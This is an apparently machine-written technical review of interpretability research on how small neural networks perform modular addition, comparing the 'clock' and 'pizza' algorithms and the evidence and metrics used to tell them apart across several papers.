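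He and colleagues tested which part of ReLU the computation depends on. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and when the units' directions are evenly spread, the contributions from x/2 cancel, leaving only those from |x|/2. If this is right, a trained network should still work when ReLU is replaced with a function that gives the same output for x and −x. They replaced ReLU in a network trained for p = 23. With |x| or x², the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which change sign when x does, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, roughly the rate for random guessing among 23 answers.

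Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the weights of a trained pizza network with two ReLU layers. For one of its circles, 44 units in the first layer had sizeable weights. When they fed these units a point at angle t on the unit circle, the weighted sum of the outputs closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), with angles in radians. The added 2 is a fixed rotation that the output weights can undo. The second layer did almost nothing, and removing its ReLU left the accuracy at 100 per cent.

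### Antipodal pairs and how networks cope with them

The pizza's logits shrink as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and they reach zero when the numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, all six opposite pairs, such as 1 and 7, average to the centre. Their sums are 8, 10, 12, 2, 4 and 6, so a pizza with only this circle can get at most one of them right. The clock's logit for the correct answer is 1 for these pairs, as it is for all others. For 1 + 7, the clock adds 30° and 210° to get 240°, the position of 8.

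When p is odd, no two points on the circle are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. With p = 59, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| never falls below about 0.027, so a pizza with one circle would get every sum right in exact arithmetic. But when the factor is at its lowest, the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by only about 0.00015, so even slight noise in the weights or in the doubling can change the answer.

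Using several frequencies mostly solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. In the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where the factor is 0.027. The factor is 0.53 on the circle with frequency 3 and 0.34 on the circle with frequency 44, so the network can identify the sum from those two circles.

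When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embeddings, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With its three main circles kept, they report an accuracy of 91.4 per cent in one place and 99.7 per cent in another. Their clock network still got every sum right when reduced to its own three main circles.

The pizza network's second remedy was to give each main circle a partner with twice its frequency. Zhong and colleagues call this partner an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. In the 12-hour example, the partner circle puts 1 at 60° and 7 at 420°, which is the same place, so their average is a full-length vector at 60°. Reversing that vector gives 240°, the position of 8 on the main circle. Similarly, 2 and 8 both lie at 120° on the partner circle, and reversing that direction gives 300°, the position of 10.

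In general, the average on the partner circle is cos w(a − b) times the unit vector at the angle w(a + b), so the network does not have to double the angle again. After the reversal, its contribution to the logit for c is

−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c).

The partner's contribution is largest for opposite numbers, where the main circle contributes nothing. For equal numbers it is negative and counts against the right answer, so the partner must have less influence than the main circle. If it has half as much, the combined factor is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos w(a − b), which stays between 0.5 and 0.75. For 10 + 3 it is 0.69, compared with 0.259 from the main circle alone.

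Yip and colleagues found the same remedy within individual units. In about 84 per cent of the units, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one, and its phase included the reversal. The wave at the doubled frequency passes through the x/2 part of ReLU, which does not affect the main circuit.

This explains an odd result in their main network. The clock formula fitted the final logits better than the pizza formula did, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they counted only the contribution of the |x|/2 part, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock. A pizza circuit that has corrected its weak spot can thus produce logits that look like a clock's, which complicates any test based on the final logits.

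The partner circles seem to matter less in Zhong and colleagues' finished network, where removing all three lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. In another network, 600 passes into training, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the partner circles form early to compensate for the main ones and are later shrunk by weight decay.

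Adding more frequencies never quite removes the effect of the factor. He and colleagues analysed a network that uses every frequency equally and squares its weighted sums instead of applying ReLU, which also squares the factor. The squared factor can be rewritten:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos w(a + b − c) = ½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

When the terms are summed over all frequencies, the first produces a peak at the right answer, and the other two produce peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 with p = 23, the main peak is at 13 and the false ones are at 20 and 6. The main peak is always the highest, and training can make the difference in height as large as necessary by increasing the weights.

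The weak spot comes from averaging the embeddings, not from ReLU, because averaging first forces each unit to apply the same direction to both numbers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead considers units that have unrelated random directions for a and b, and whose output direction is the sum of the two. For any odd prime p, the probability that such a network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

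Each unit of such a network still has the factor, but it is small for different pairs in different units, so the total no longer depends on a − b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the same rule, that the output direction equals the sum of the input directions, in a trained network with p = 15 and 1,024 units. A circuit that receives the two embeddings separately can thus produce a clock's logits with ReLU units alone, so the clock and the pizza are not the only ways to add numbers from a circle.

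### What the intermediate results preserve

The sums 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both equal 1 modulo 12. The clock computes the same point, (0.866, 0.5), for both, so the result alone doesn't determine which numbers were added. For p = 59, the clock maps 3,481 ordered pairs to 59 points, one for each sum.

The pizza's average is (0.25, 0.067) for 10 and 3, and (−0.933, −0.25) for 6 and 7, which is on the opposite side of the centre and nearly four times as far out. The correct answer's logit is 0.259 for the first sum and 0.966 for the second.

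The average determines the two numbers, but not their order, unless it is at the centre. The numbers lie at equal angles on either side of the average's direction, and the cosine of that angle is the average's length. For 10 and 3, the average has direction 15° and length 0.259, the cosine of 75°, so the numbers lie at 15° + 75° = 90°, the position of 3, and 15° − 75° = −60°, the position of 10.

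| Intermediate result | Distinct points for p = 12 | Distinct points for p = 59 | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, after multiplying | 12 | 59 | The sum |
| Pizza, after averaging | 73 | 1,770 | The unordered pair, unless antipodal |
| Pizza, after exact doubling | 37 | 1,770 | The sum and the distance between the numbers |

Doubling the angle loses some of this information when p is even. On the 12-hour face, the average of 4 and 9 is directly opposite that of 10 and 3 and equally far from the centre, so doubling sends both averages to the same point. Both pairs add up to 1, so the answer is unaffected. When p is odd, no two averages are opposite, and the sum and the distance still determine the pair. The pair can be recovered even from the final logits, because the distance can be worked out from their overall size, and it becomes unrecoverable only when the network picks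 the highest logit.

However, a state can preserve information that no later step uses. The length of the pizza's average encodes how far apart the two numbers are, but the task requires only the sum. The length acts as an unwanted scale factor on the logits, and the partner circles partly cancel its effect.

The clock's result also has the same format as its inputs. The point (0.866, 0.5) is exactly the embedding of 1, so a second clock circuit could take it as an input and add another number. To add 4, it would rotate the point by 120°, from 30° to 150°, which is the position of 5.

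The pizza's result points in the right direction but is too short. If a second pizza circuit averaged it with the embedding of 4, the average would point closer to the longer vector, at about 105° instead of 75°. Doubling that angle would give roughly 211°, close to the position of 7. The network would have to restore the result to full length before using it again. Networks trained to add only two numbers never need to do this, so their training doesn't favor a reusable result.

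## Testing which algorithm a trained network runs

A clock circuit and a pizza circuit can both get every sum right, so accuracy does not show which one a network runs. The evidence has to come from the sizes of the logits, how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings, or what happens when a researcher removes part of the network.

Zhong and colleagues tried all three on two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model A, their example of a pizza, has constant attention weights, while Model B, their example of a clock, has ordinary ones. The opening of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels once, but the rest of the paper treats Model A as the pizza.

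### Gradient symmetricity

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each value in the embedding changes. If a network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, a small change to E(a) has the same effect as the same change to E(b), so the two gradients are identical. The gradients usually differ in a clock. It multiplies coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other, so the effect of changing E(a) depends on E(b).

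Zhong and colleagues turn this into a score called gradient symmetricity:

s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E(a), ∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E(b))

Here Q(a, b, c) is the logit for candidate c when the inputs are a and b, and the sum runs over a set S of triples (a, b, c). The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score is the average of this cosine between the two gradients.

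For an ideal clock with one circle, the gradients with respect to E(a) and E(b) are unit vectors at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). The cosine of the angle between them is cos w(a − b). For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour face, it is −0.866, so the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Positive and negative values cancel over all triples, so an ideal clock scores 0.

Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. Model A probably falls just short of 100 because a direct connection around its attention layer adds an extra copy of the second number's embedding. Model B scores well above 0, probably because an attention layer passes on the average of the embeddings along with their products, and the average contributes equally to both gradients.

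A score near 100 per cent is evidence only about the first step, because any network that starts by adding the two embeddings will get it, even if they lie on a line instead of a circle. A low score shows that the later layers treat the two embeddings differently, but multiplying coordinates is only one way of doing that. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the score to rule out the clock algorithm, but not to show that a network runs the pizza algorithm.

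They also computed it from 100 of the 205,379 triples, chosen at random. For an ideal clock with one circle, this gives a sampling error of about 0.07, which is far too small to explain the gap between the two models but could matter for a network with a middling score.

### Distance irrelevance

The second score uses only the logits of correct answers. When c is the true sum, the pizza's logit on one circle reduces to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, while the clock's is the same for every pair. Write L(i, j) for the logit that a network gives to the correct answer for i + j. Distance irrelevance is

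q = [(1/p) Σ_d std_i L(i, i + d)] / std_{i,j} L(i, j)

where d runs over the p possible differences and std is the standard deviation. The numerator is how much the correct logit varies, on average, among pairs with the same difference. The denominator is how much it varies among all pairs. If the difference alone fixes the logit, as in an ideal pizza with any number of circles, q is 0. If the difference is no help in predicting the logit, q is close to 1.

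Model A had a q of 0.17 and Model B a q of 0.85. Squaring q gives roughly the share of variance that the difference leaves unexplained, so the difference explains about 97 per cent of the variance in Model A's correct logits and about 28 per cent in Model B's.

The score q is undefined for an ideal clock, because its correct logits are all equal and both standard deviations are zero, so q is not a scale from pizza to clock. A trained clock has a score only because it is imperfect, and the score depends on how its correct logits vary. The score would be exactly 1 for an odd p if they varied only with the sum a + b, and about 0.99 for p = 59 if they varied at random. A high score therefore means that the pizza's factor was not detected, which is also true of many networks that are not clocks.

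Zhong and colleagues found such a case in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. These networks had very high distance irrelevance, although they have no attention layer to perform multiplication. When only one circle was kept, their correct logits looked similar to a clock's but not identical. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work.

A pizza can also score high, because the partner circles described earlier partly cancel the factor that depends on a − b. Once that variation is small, other variation dominates the score. Gradient symmetricity helps here, because a pizza with partner circles still adds its embeddings first and so scores close to 100 per cent on that measure.

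When the two scores conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence of a pizza. In their main experiments, low distance irrelevance almost always came with gradient symmetricity close to 100 per cent. They describe pizzas as typically having a distance irrelevance from 0 to 0.4 and clocks from 0.4 to 1, but they use 0.6 as the cut-off when they sort their training runs, so a network at 0.5 could be classed as either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later recomputed both scores over all inputs and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention.

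### Circle isolation

Both scores describe the whole network, but a network usually has several circles. Circle isolation examines them one at a time. Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding table to two principal components, so that all the embeddings lay on a single circle. They left every other weight unchanged and ran the network on all the sums.

Model A got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and most of them right with three, while Model B got all of them right with three. The pattern of errors is more informative than these totals. With one circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts for numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

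Unexpectedly, Model B's correct logits varied with a + b when only one circle was left, whereas an ideal clock's would be constant. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without noise, so that pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but then scores the candidates imperfectly when it has only one circle. This would explain why pairs with the same sum get the same logit. They did not check this by examining the intermediate point directly.

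The same method gives good evidence that the three partner circles do what the theory of accompanying pizzas predicts. With only those circles in its embeddings, Model A got 16.7 per cent of the sums right. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each partner circle, the formula −cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c) accounted for 97.2 to 97.7 per cent of the variance in the logits.

Isolating one circle can change the computation being measured. Whether a ReLU unit is on depends on its whole weighted sum. If several circles contribute to that sum, removing all but one may switch the unit on or off, and the network will then process the remaining circle in a way the intact network never did. This risk is small when each unit responds mainly to one frequency, as Yip and colleagues found in their main pizza network.

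Isolating a main circle also removes its partner, leaving a purer pizza circuit than the one in the intact network. This helps in finding the mechanism, but it makes the intact network's logits appear to depend more on a − b than they do.

### Comparing formulas with the logits

After isolating a circle, a researcher can compare the network's logits with those that each algorithm predicts. Zhong and colleagues did this for each main circle in Model A, using all 205,379 of the model's logits, including those for wrong answers. The pizza formula accounted for 99.18, 99.18 and 99.28 per cent of the variance, compared with 75.41, 75.62 and 75.38 per cent for the clock formula.

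The wrong formula still reaches 75 per cent because the two formulas rise and fall together. Both contain the term cos w(a + b − c), and the pizza formula only multiplies it by an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is never negative.

The overlap is easy to calculate. Over all triples, a − b and a + b − c vary independently, so the shared term drops out of the squared correlation between the formulas. That leaves the squared average of the extra factor divided by the average of its square:

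(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

Each ideal formula thus explains 81 per cent of the other's variance. Sager and colleagues got the same figure by fitting each formula to artificial logits generated from the other. A researcher who tried only the clock formula on a perfect pizza network would get a fit of 0.81 and might well conclude that the network was a slightly noisy clock.

| Measure | Ideal pizza | Model A | Ideal clock | Model B |
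|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.9937 | 0 | 0.3336 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | Undefined | 0.85 |
| Variance explained by pizza formula, one circle | 1 | About 0.992 | 0.81 | Not reported |
| Variance explained by clock formula, one circle | 0.81 | About 0.75 | 1 | Not reported |

Trying both formulas and choosing the better fit is safer, but it can still give the wrong answer, as it would for the main pizza network of Yip and colleagues, whose partner circles make its logits look like a clock's. If each partner has λ times the influence of its main circle, the factor in front of cos w(a + b − c) becomes

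|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − λ cos w(a − b)

With λ = 0.36, this factor is so nearly constant that the clock formula should explain 0.98 of the variance and the pizza formula 0.87, almost exactly what Yip and colleagues measured. They also fitted the formulas to only the contribution of the absolute-value part of ReLU, which avoids the problem.

### What the pizza formula adds

Because the clock and pizza formulas overlap so much, it is more informative to measure what one explains that the other cannot. Sager and colleagues first fitted the logits with waves in a + b − c, as in the clock formula, then added the pizza's waves and recorded the gain in explained variance. For artificial pizza logits, the clock waves explained 0.81 of the variance and the pizza's waves added the remaining 0.19. The gain was 0.001 for random noise and never more than 0.0012 for their trained networks.

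The second statistic, distance irrelevance, was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the same networks. For p = 31, the value used, correct logits that varied purely at random would score about 0.98, so these scores are no evidence that the correct logit depends on the difference between the input numbers.

These results held for every learning rule tested that led to delayed generalisation, and they are good evidence against an ordinary pizza circuit. They are weaker evidence against a pizza circuit with partner circles, because with λ = 0.36, as above, the expected gain shrinks from 0.19 to a little under 0.01, and a slightly stronger partner would shrink it further.

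Sager and colleagues also show that an account of a network can be right even if it fits the logits poorly. The waves in a + b − c explained only 0.57 of the variance in the logits of networks trained in the standard way, and 0.42 after the researchers had evened out the corrections to each neuron. When they fitted the waves on training pairs only and used the fitted function instead of the network, it still got every unseen sum right in both cases, so most of the variance it missed evidently had little to do with choosing the answer.

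They also tested the account by intervention and found that the networks rely on the waves the formula describes. A network with p = 31 has 15 possible frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest in the first-layer weights of the standard networks gave 97 per cent accuracy on unseen sums, compared with 58 per cent for eight chosen at random. Removing the eight strongest reduced accuracy to 6 per cent, while removing eight at random reduced it to 44 per cent.

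These results do not show that the networks are clocks in the sense used here, because they leave open whether any of the networks multiplies coordinates. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and no attention. They received the two numbers as one-hot lists placed side by side, so they had no embedding table shared by both numbers. As the previous section explained, a circuit that receives the two numbers separately can produce a clock's logits with ReLU units alone. The results count against the pizza in networks of this design, but not in transformers with constant attention, where Zhong and colleagues found it.

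### Changing the amount of attention

Models A and B differ in whether their attention weights can vary, so Zhong and colleagues asked what happens in between. They introduced an attention rate, α, and replaced each head's attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, like Model B, and at α = 0 its attention is constant, like Model A. Yip and colleagues describe this scale the wrong way round in their background section, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers together.

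Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. These networks had a width of 128, meaning that each embedding had 128 values. In a second set, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. They trained each network for 20,000 passes over 80 per cent of the pairs, then kept only the networks that had circular embeddings and got every unseen sum right.

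Most of these networks had either the low gradient symmetricity of a clock or the low distance irrelevance of a pizza. Pizzas were more common at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. The attention rate at which clocks became more common rose almost linearly with network width.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to competition between the attention layer and the linear layers. Widening a network gives the linear layers longer vectors, but each attention weight is still a single number, so attention gains less. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from other effects of width.

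The reliability of the boundary also depends on the scores used to draw it. Zhong and colleagues sorted the runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98 per cent and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then drew the boundary by logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. The experiment shows that the scores change with attention and width, but it shows a change of algorithm only if the scores identify the algorithms correctly.

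At α = 0 the result is partly built in, because the network can only add its embeddings before the first ReLU layer and so cannot multiply them in attention. The trend suggested that a wide enough network might learn a pizza even with full attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at α = 1. After several tries they got one with circular embeddings, distance irrelevance of 0.156 and gradient symmetricity of 0.995. By both scores it is a pizza, and a slightly clearer one than Model A. One network is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a network can score as a pizza without constant attention.

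Zhong and colleagues still found both clock and pizza networks, and the shift between them, when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave each position its own embedding table, or added an equals sign to the input. Some of the circular networks with two to four layers also scored as pizzas.

The result can also depend on when the network is tested. In one network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared in the logits early in training and then faded. A researcher who tested that network too soon might have misclassified it.

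### Networks that may do both

The scores change gradually across the boundary, which Zhong and colleagues take as a hint that some networks are hybrids. They suggest that a hybrid could use some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas, but they did not reverse-engineer one to show this, so such hybrids are unconfirmed.

A middling gradient symmetricity score would not be enough to identify the algorithm. The score averages over the whole network, so a network with one clock circle and one pizza circle could score about the same as a network that partly multiplies and partly averages on every circle. The second is possible because the attention layer's output can contain both the products and the average for the same circle. Isolating each circle and computing both scores for it would help distinguish the two networks.

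If a hybrid network used one circle as a clock and another as a pizza, the two could be compared within a single network, although they would normally have different frequencies and so different labelled distances. If a hybrid used the same circle in both ways at once, there would be only one vehicle, and anyone who ties content to use would have to decide whether that vehicle has one content or two.

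## Checking whether trained networks contain two distinct mechanisms

Scores such as gradient symmetricity can differ between networks that work in much the same way. Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, argue that this is true of clocks and pizzas. If they are right, the transformers that Zhong and colleagues classed as clocks begin by adding the embeddings, as pizzas do, and training has not produced the two ways of reading the embedding that the puzzle is about.

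### Simple neurons and approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues begin with the units of the first ReLU layer. Before ReLU, they find, a unit's weighted sum is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ fix the values of a and b at which the two waves peak. They call such a unit a simple neuron. If its waves peak at a = 10 and b = 3 on the 12-hour face, its output weights favour the candidate 1.

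A simple neuron contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b. In an ideal clock, attention has already formed these products, so the same weighted sum would be cos(w(a + b) + φ). The form of the neurons therefore shows whether a network multiplied the waves before its first ReLU.

McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers, using either constant or ordinary attention, from ten random starts for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Simple neurons fitted the first layer closely with both kinds of attention. The researchers then replaced the units with the fitted waves, allowing products only in later layers, and the networks still got every sum right over a wide range of settings. This replacement is better evidence than the fit alone, but it does not show that first-layer products contribute nothing, because a network with several circles can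 lose some of its signal without making mistakes.

They call the algorithm that all these networks share the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine the number modulo 12. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. The remainder for 3 narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, the remainder for 4 narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is in both lists. A circle with frequency 4 puts 1, 4, 7 and 10 at the same point, and a circle with frequency 3 does the same for 1, 5 and 9.

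A prime such as 59 allows no exact groups, so McCracken and colleagues use "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers on a circle. Around 0, such a run could be 45, 52, 0, 7, 14 at frequency 17 and 19, 39, 0, 20, 40 at frequency 3, and only 0 is in both. They estimate that about ln p randomly chosen frequencies give a 50% chance that the right answer beats every other by a comfortable margin. For p = 113, ln p is about 4.7, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with p in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention.

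This shared algorithm is too general to settle whether there are two mechanisms. A ReLU unit that receives a single wave responds on an arc of the circle, whether the wave comes from an average or a product, so an ideal clock would also fit the template. McCracken and colleagues accept this, writing that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features. They place the unity at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. The puzzle is about how the reader uses the circle, and at that level their template allows both mechanisms.

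### Matched phases give a disc

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, about the shape that the units' weighted sums form. If a simple neuron's two phases are equal, its weighted sum is

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the average of the embeddings. Every unit with that frequency combines the same two quantities, so their joint activity has only two dimensions, however many units there are, and the pairs of numbers form the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the units combine four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the pairs form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, with at least two units, the first case almost surely gives exactly two dimensions. They state that any other relation between the phases gives four.

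The theorem does not give the flatness of the torus when the phases nearly match, as they do in trained networks, but it can be calculated. If a unit's phases differ by Δ, positive and negative differences are equally common, and the units' directions are spread evenly, then the share of the variance in the plane of the disc is the average of cos²(Δ/2). This share is 1 when the phases match and ½ when they are independent, in which case each of the four dimensions holds a quarter of the variance.

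### The disc inside the example clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had released as their example of a clock. For its units with frequency 21, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc almost identical to the one from Model A. By the formula above, the phases typically differed by less than about 11°. In a network that placed its embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance.

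The percentage alone would not rule out a clock, because an ideal clock's units also have two dimensions. But in an ideal clock, all pairs with the same sum coincide, so the points form a circle with an empty interior. The filled disc therefore counts against a clock. The activity after ReLU also looked like a pizza's, since it was strongest when a and b were close and weakened as they moved apart.

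This is hard to reconcile with the circle-isolation experiment of Zhong and colleagues, in which Model B's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b. A small product term might explain both results. If each unit also received ε cos(w(a + b) + θ), with its own phase θ, that term would account for 1 per cent of the variance when ε is about 0.14. When p = 59 and the two numbers are as close to opposite on the circle as possible, the two ordinary waves almost cancel, leaving an amplitude of only 0.053. A product term too weak to alter the plot could therefore be larger than the ordinary waves on the pairs where a pizza circuit is weakest. Testing this would require removing the product terms from Model B and checking whether it then fails on those pairs.

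The plot also covers only one frequency of a network with at least three main circles, so the network could still be a hybrid that processes another circle differently.

### A survey of 703 networks per design

To see what is typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other placed them side by side. For each unit, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which for a simple neuron with matched phases lies on the diagonal, where a = b. They also recorded the centre of mass of each unit's activity as a second estimate of the same phases.

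The peaks were concentrated near the diagonal in both kinds of transformer but widely scattered in the side-by-side networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and rises as their samples become easier to tell apart.

The paper reports two different sets of distances between the two kinds of transformer, without explaining the difference. A figure caption gives 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres of mass, while an appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. The main text also cites the wrong table, which measures how far the peaks lie from the diagonal. In both sets, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to the other designs, so these slips do not affect the ranking.

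The values below come from the appendix tables.

| Measure | Ordinary vs constant attention | Ordinary attention vs adding, no attention | Ordinary attention vs side by side, no attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of peak | 0.0338 | 0.1239 | 0.1723 |
| Position of centre of mass | 0.0210 | 0.0689 | 0.1947 |
| Peak's distance from diagonal | 0.0705 | 0.3888 | 0.5695 |
| Centre of mass's distance from diagonal | 0.0520 | 0.7517 | 0.6391 |
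| Gradient symmetricity | 0.7750 | 0.9688 | 1.2360 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.2078 | 0.7079 | 1.0990 |

The first four rows support the claim that the two kinds of transformer have similar phases, but they give less support to the claim that both do plain vector addition. In the fourth row, transformers with ordinary attention are slightly further from the adding networks than from the side-by-side ones. This is partly an effect of the measure. The phases in the adding networks match perfectly, so the measure easily detects even a small spread in another design, and a high value need not mean a large difference in phase.

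The fifth row fits the single-mechanism thesis least well. Gradient symmetricity separates the two kinds of transformer almost as well as it separates ordinary attention from plain addition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the distance as small in their text, but label it a "very strong difference" in their table. They treat the transformers as nearly the same as the adding networks in the main text, but conclude in the appendix that the transformers are "far from vector addition".

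Networks can have similar phases but different gradients. The phases depend on how units respond to the 59 embeddings the network has. The gradients also reflect how the attention weights would change if an embedding moved slightly, and constant weights cannot change. The scores of individual networks also overlap, because those with ordinary attention vary widely. The survey therefore suggests that the designs differ in degree and don't divide cleanly into two kinds.

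### What the topology adds

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. They did this for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random starts for each. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the adding networks mostly produced discs, while the side-by-side networks produced tori. From the second layer on, the transformers and adding networks produced discs or circles, and the side-by-side networks produced circles.

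These results confirm that a first-layer circle, the mark of an ideal clock, is at least uncommon. They are less informative about the later stages. The method classified some logits as discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. An exact pizza would cause this error, because its logits for one frequency almost vanish when the numbers are nearly opposite, leaving only a tiny hole in the middle. Betti numbers also can't show how much a product term contributes, because slightly distorting a disc doesn't change them.

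### Does the ideal clock occur in training?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem can't establish this by itself, because it assumes simple neurons and so excludes products. The conclusion depends on the evidence that trained units are simple.

The survey provides some of that evidence, even though its method of reading phases relies on the same assumption. A pure clock unit would respond equally to all 59 pairs with a given sum, so its recorded peak could lie at any distance from the diagonal. If such units were common, the peaks would be far more scattered than they are. But a unit that mostly adds and has a small product term would still peak near the diagonal, and the survey would count it as simple.

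In the transformers with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer units that combined the simple form with a wave in a + b at the same frequency. They interpret attention as a weak non-linearity that can supply products to a few units but not to all of them. So the multiplication that defines the clock does occur in these networks, but it is a minor part of a computation that is mainly addition.

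Differences in training limit the comparison with the 2023 experiments. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, all at once, with a weight decay of 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90 per cent, in batches of 59, with penalties on large weights of 0.000025 for ordinary attention and 0.000001 for constant attention. They give the size of the hidden layer as 1,024 units in one place and 512 in another. The two papers apply the weight penalties through different training rules, so the values are not directly comparable, but the training conditions clearly differ. If strong weight decay favours clocks, the survey by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could have missed them. The disc in Model B therefore matters a great deal, because that network came from the original experiments.

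### Evidence from 2026

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) provide independent evidence that a transformer can add embeddings even when its attention is free to multiply. They trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary learned attention weights to do addition modulo 59. Given a string such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", the network had to find the number assigned to b before it could add 19 to get 36.

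The last block of layers received almost exactly the sum of two vectors, one for each number. The network produced both vectors by passing the numbers' embeddings through the same matrix. When Exoo and colleagues computed this sum directly and gave it to the last block, bypassing the rest of the network, the answer was right for 99.94 per cent of pairs. The units' weighted sums also matched the simple form almost perfectly. Since both numbers go through the same matrix, each unit must have matched phases, which gives a disc.

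Exoo and colleagues analysed a single training run in detail, and their task may favour addition. The attention layers have to locate the right numbers whatever their values, which may leave less room for weights that vary with those values. Still, the result shows that the disc appears in networks from more than one research group.

The diffusion model of Kim and colleagues is the closest thing to a trained clock in the work discussed here, and it counts against any general claim that training never produces one. Products of waves dominated its activations before the next nonlinear layer, while waves that depend on a single number had largely disappeared. The coefficients that match the angle-addition identities come from directions the researchers chose because they track the right answer, so some agreement was likely. But products also dominated across the layer as a whole, which that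 choice can't explain.

Kim and colleagues' result does not contradict the findings about small transformers that score candidate answers, because the diffusion model has a different task and output. The diffusion model's vehicle would also be harder to match to a pizza network's, because Kim and colleagues found the circle in activations that the attention layer computes from pictures of letters, not in an embedding table.

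Some researchers still treat the clock and the pizza as separate solutions. Nguyen (*The Discrete-Log Clock*, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 112. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, 496 of the 512 units had more than 85 per cent of their variation at one frequency, and the embedding had four main frequencies.

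Nguyen calls this a clock because the units' activity varies periodically with the sum of the exponents. This periodicity is good evidence that the network turns multiplication into addition, but a pizza also computes a function of the sum. Nguyen did not fit the pizza formula or compute either of Zhong and colleagues' scores, so the name "clock" is not evidence about which reader the network has.

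### One map with several factorings

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose a way to describe all these networks together. Two circular embeddings placed side by side are a point on a torus, and adding the numbers takes that point to a point on a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

They hypothesize that all the designs approximate this map but break it into different intermediate steps. The adding networks and the transformers flatten the torus into a disc, then turn the disc into a ring. The side-by-side networks keep the torus and then map it to the circle.

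The map is the clock's formula, so on this hypothesis every network approximates what an ideal clock computes exactly. Much of that agreement follows from the task, because any network that starts from circles and computes the right sum must end up with something that depends on a + b. The hypothesis is more informative in limiting the intermediate shapes to the torus and its projections, and two networks can still differ in mechanism at that intermediate stage.

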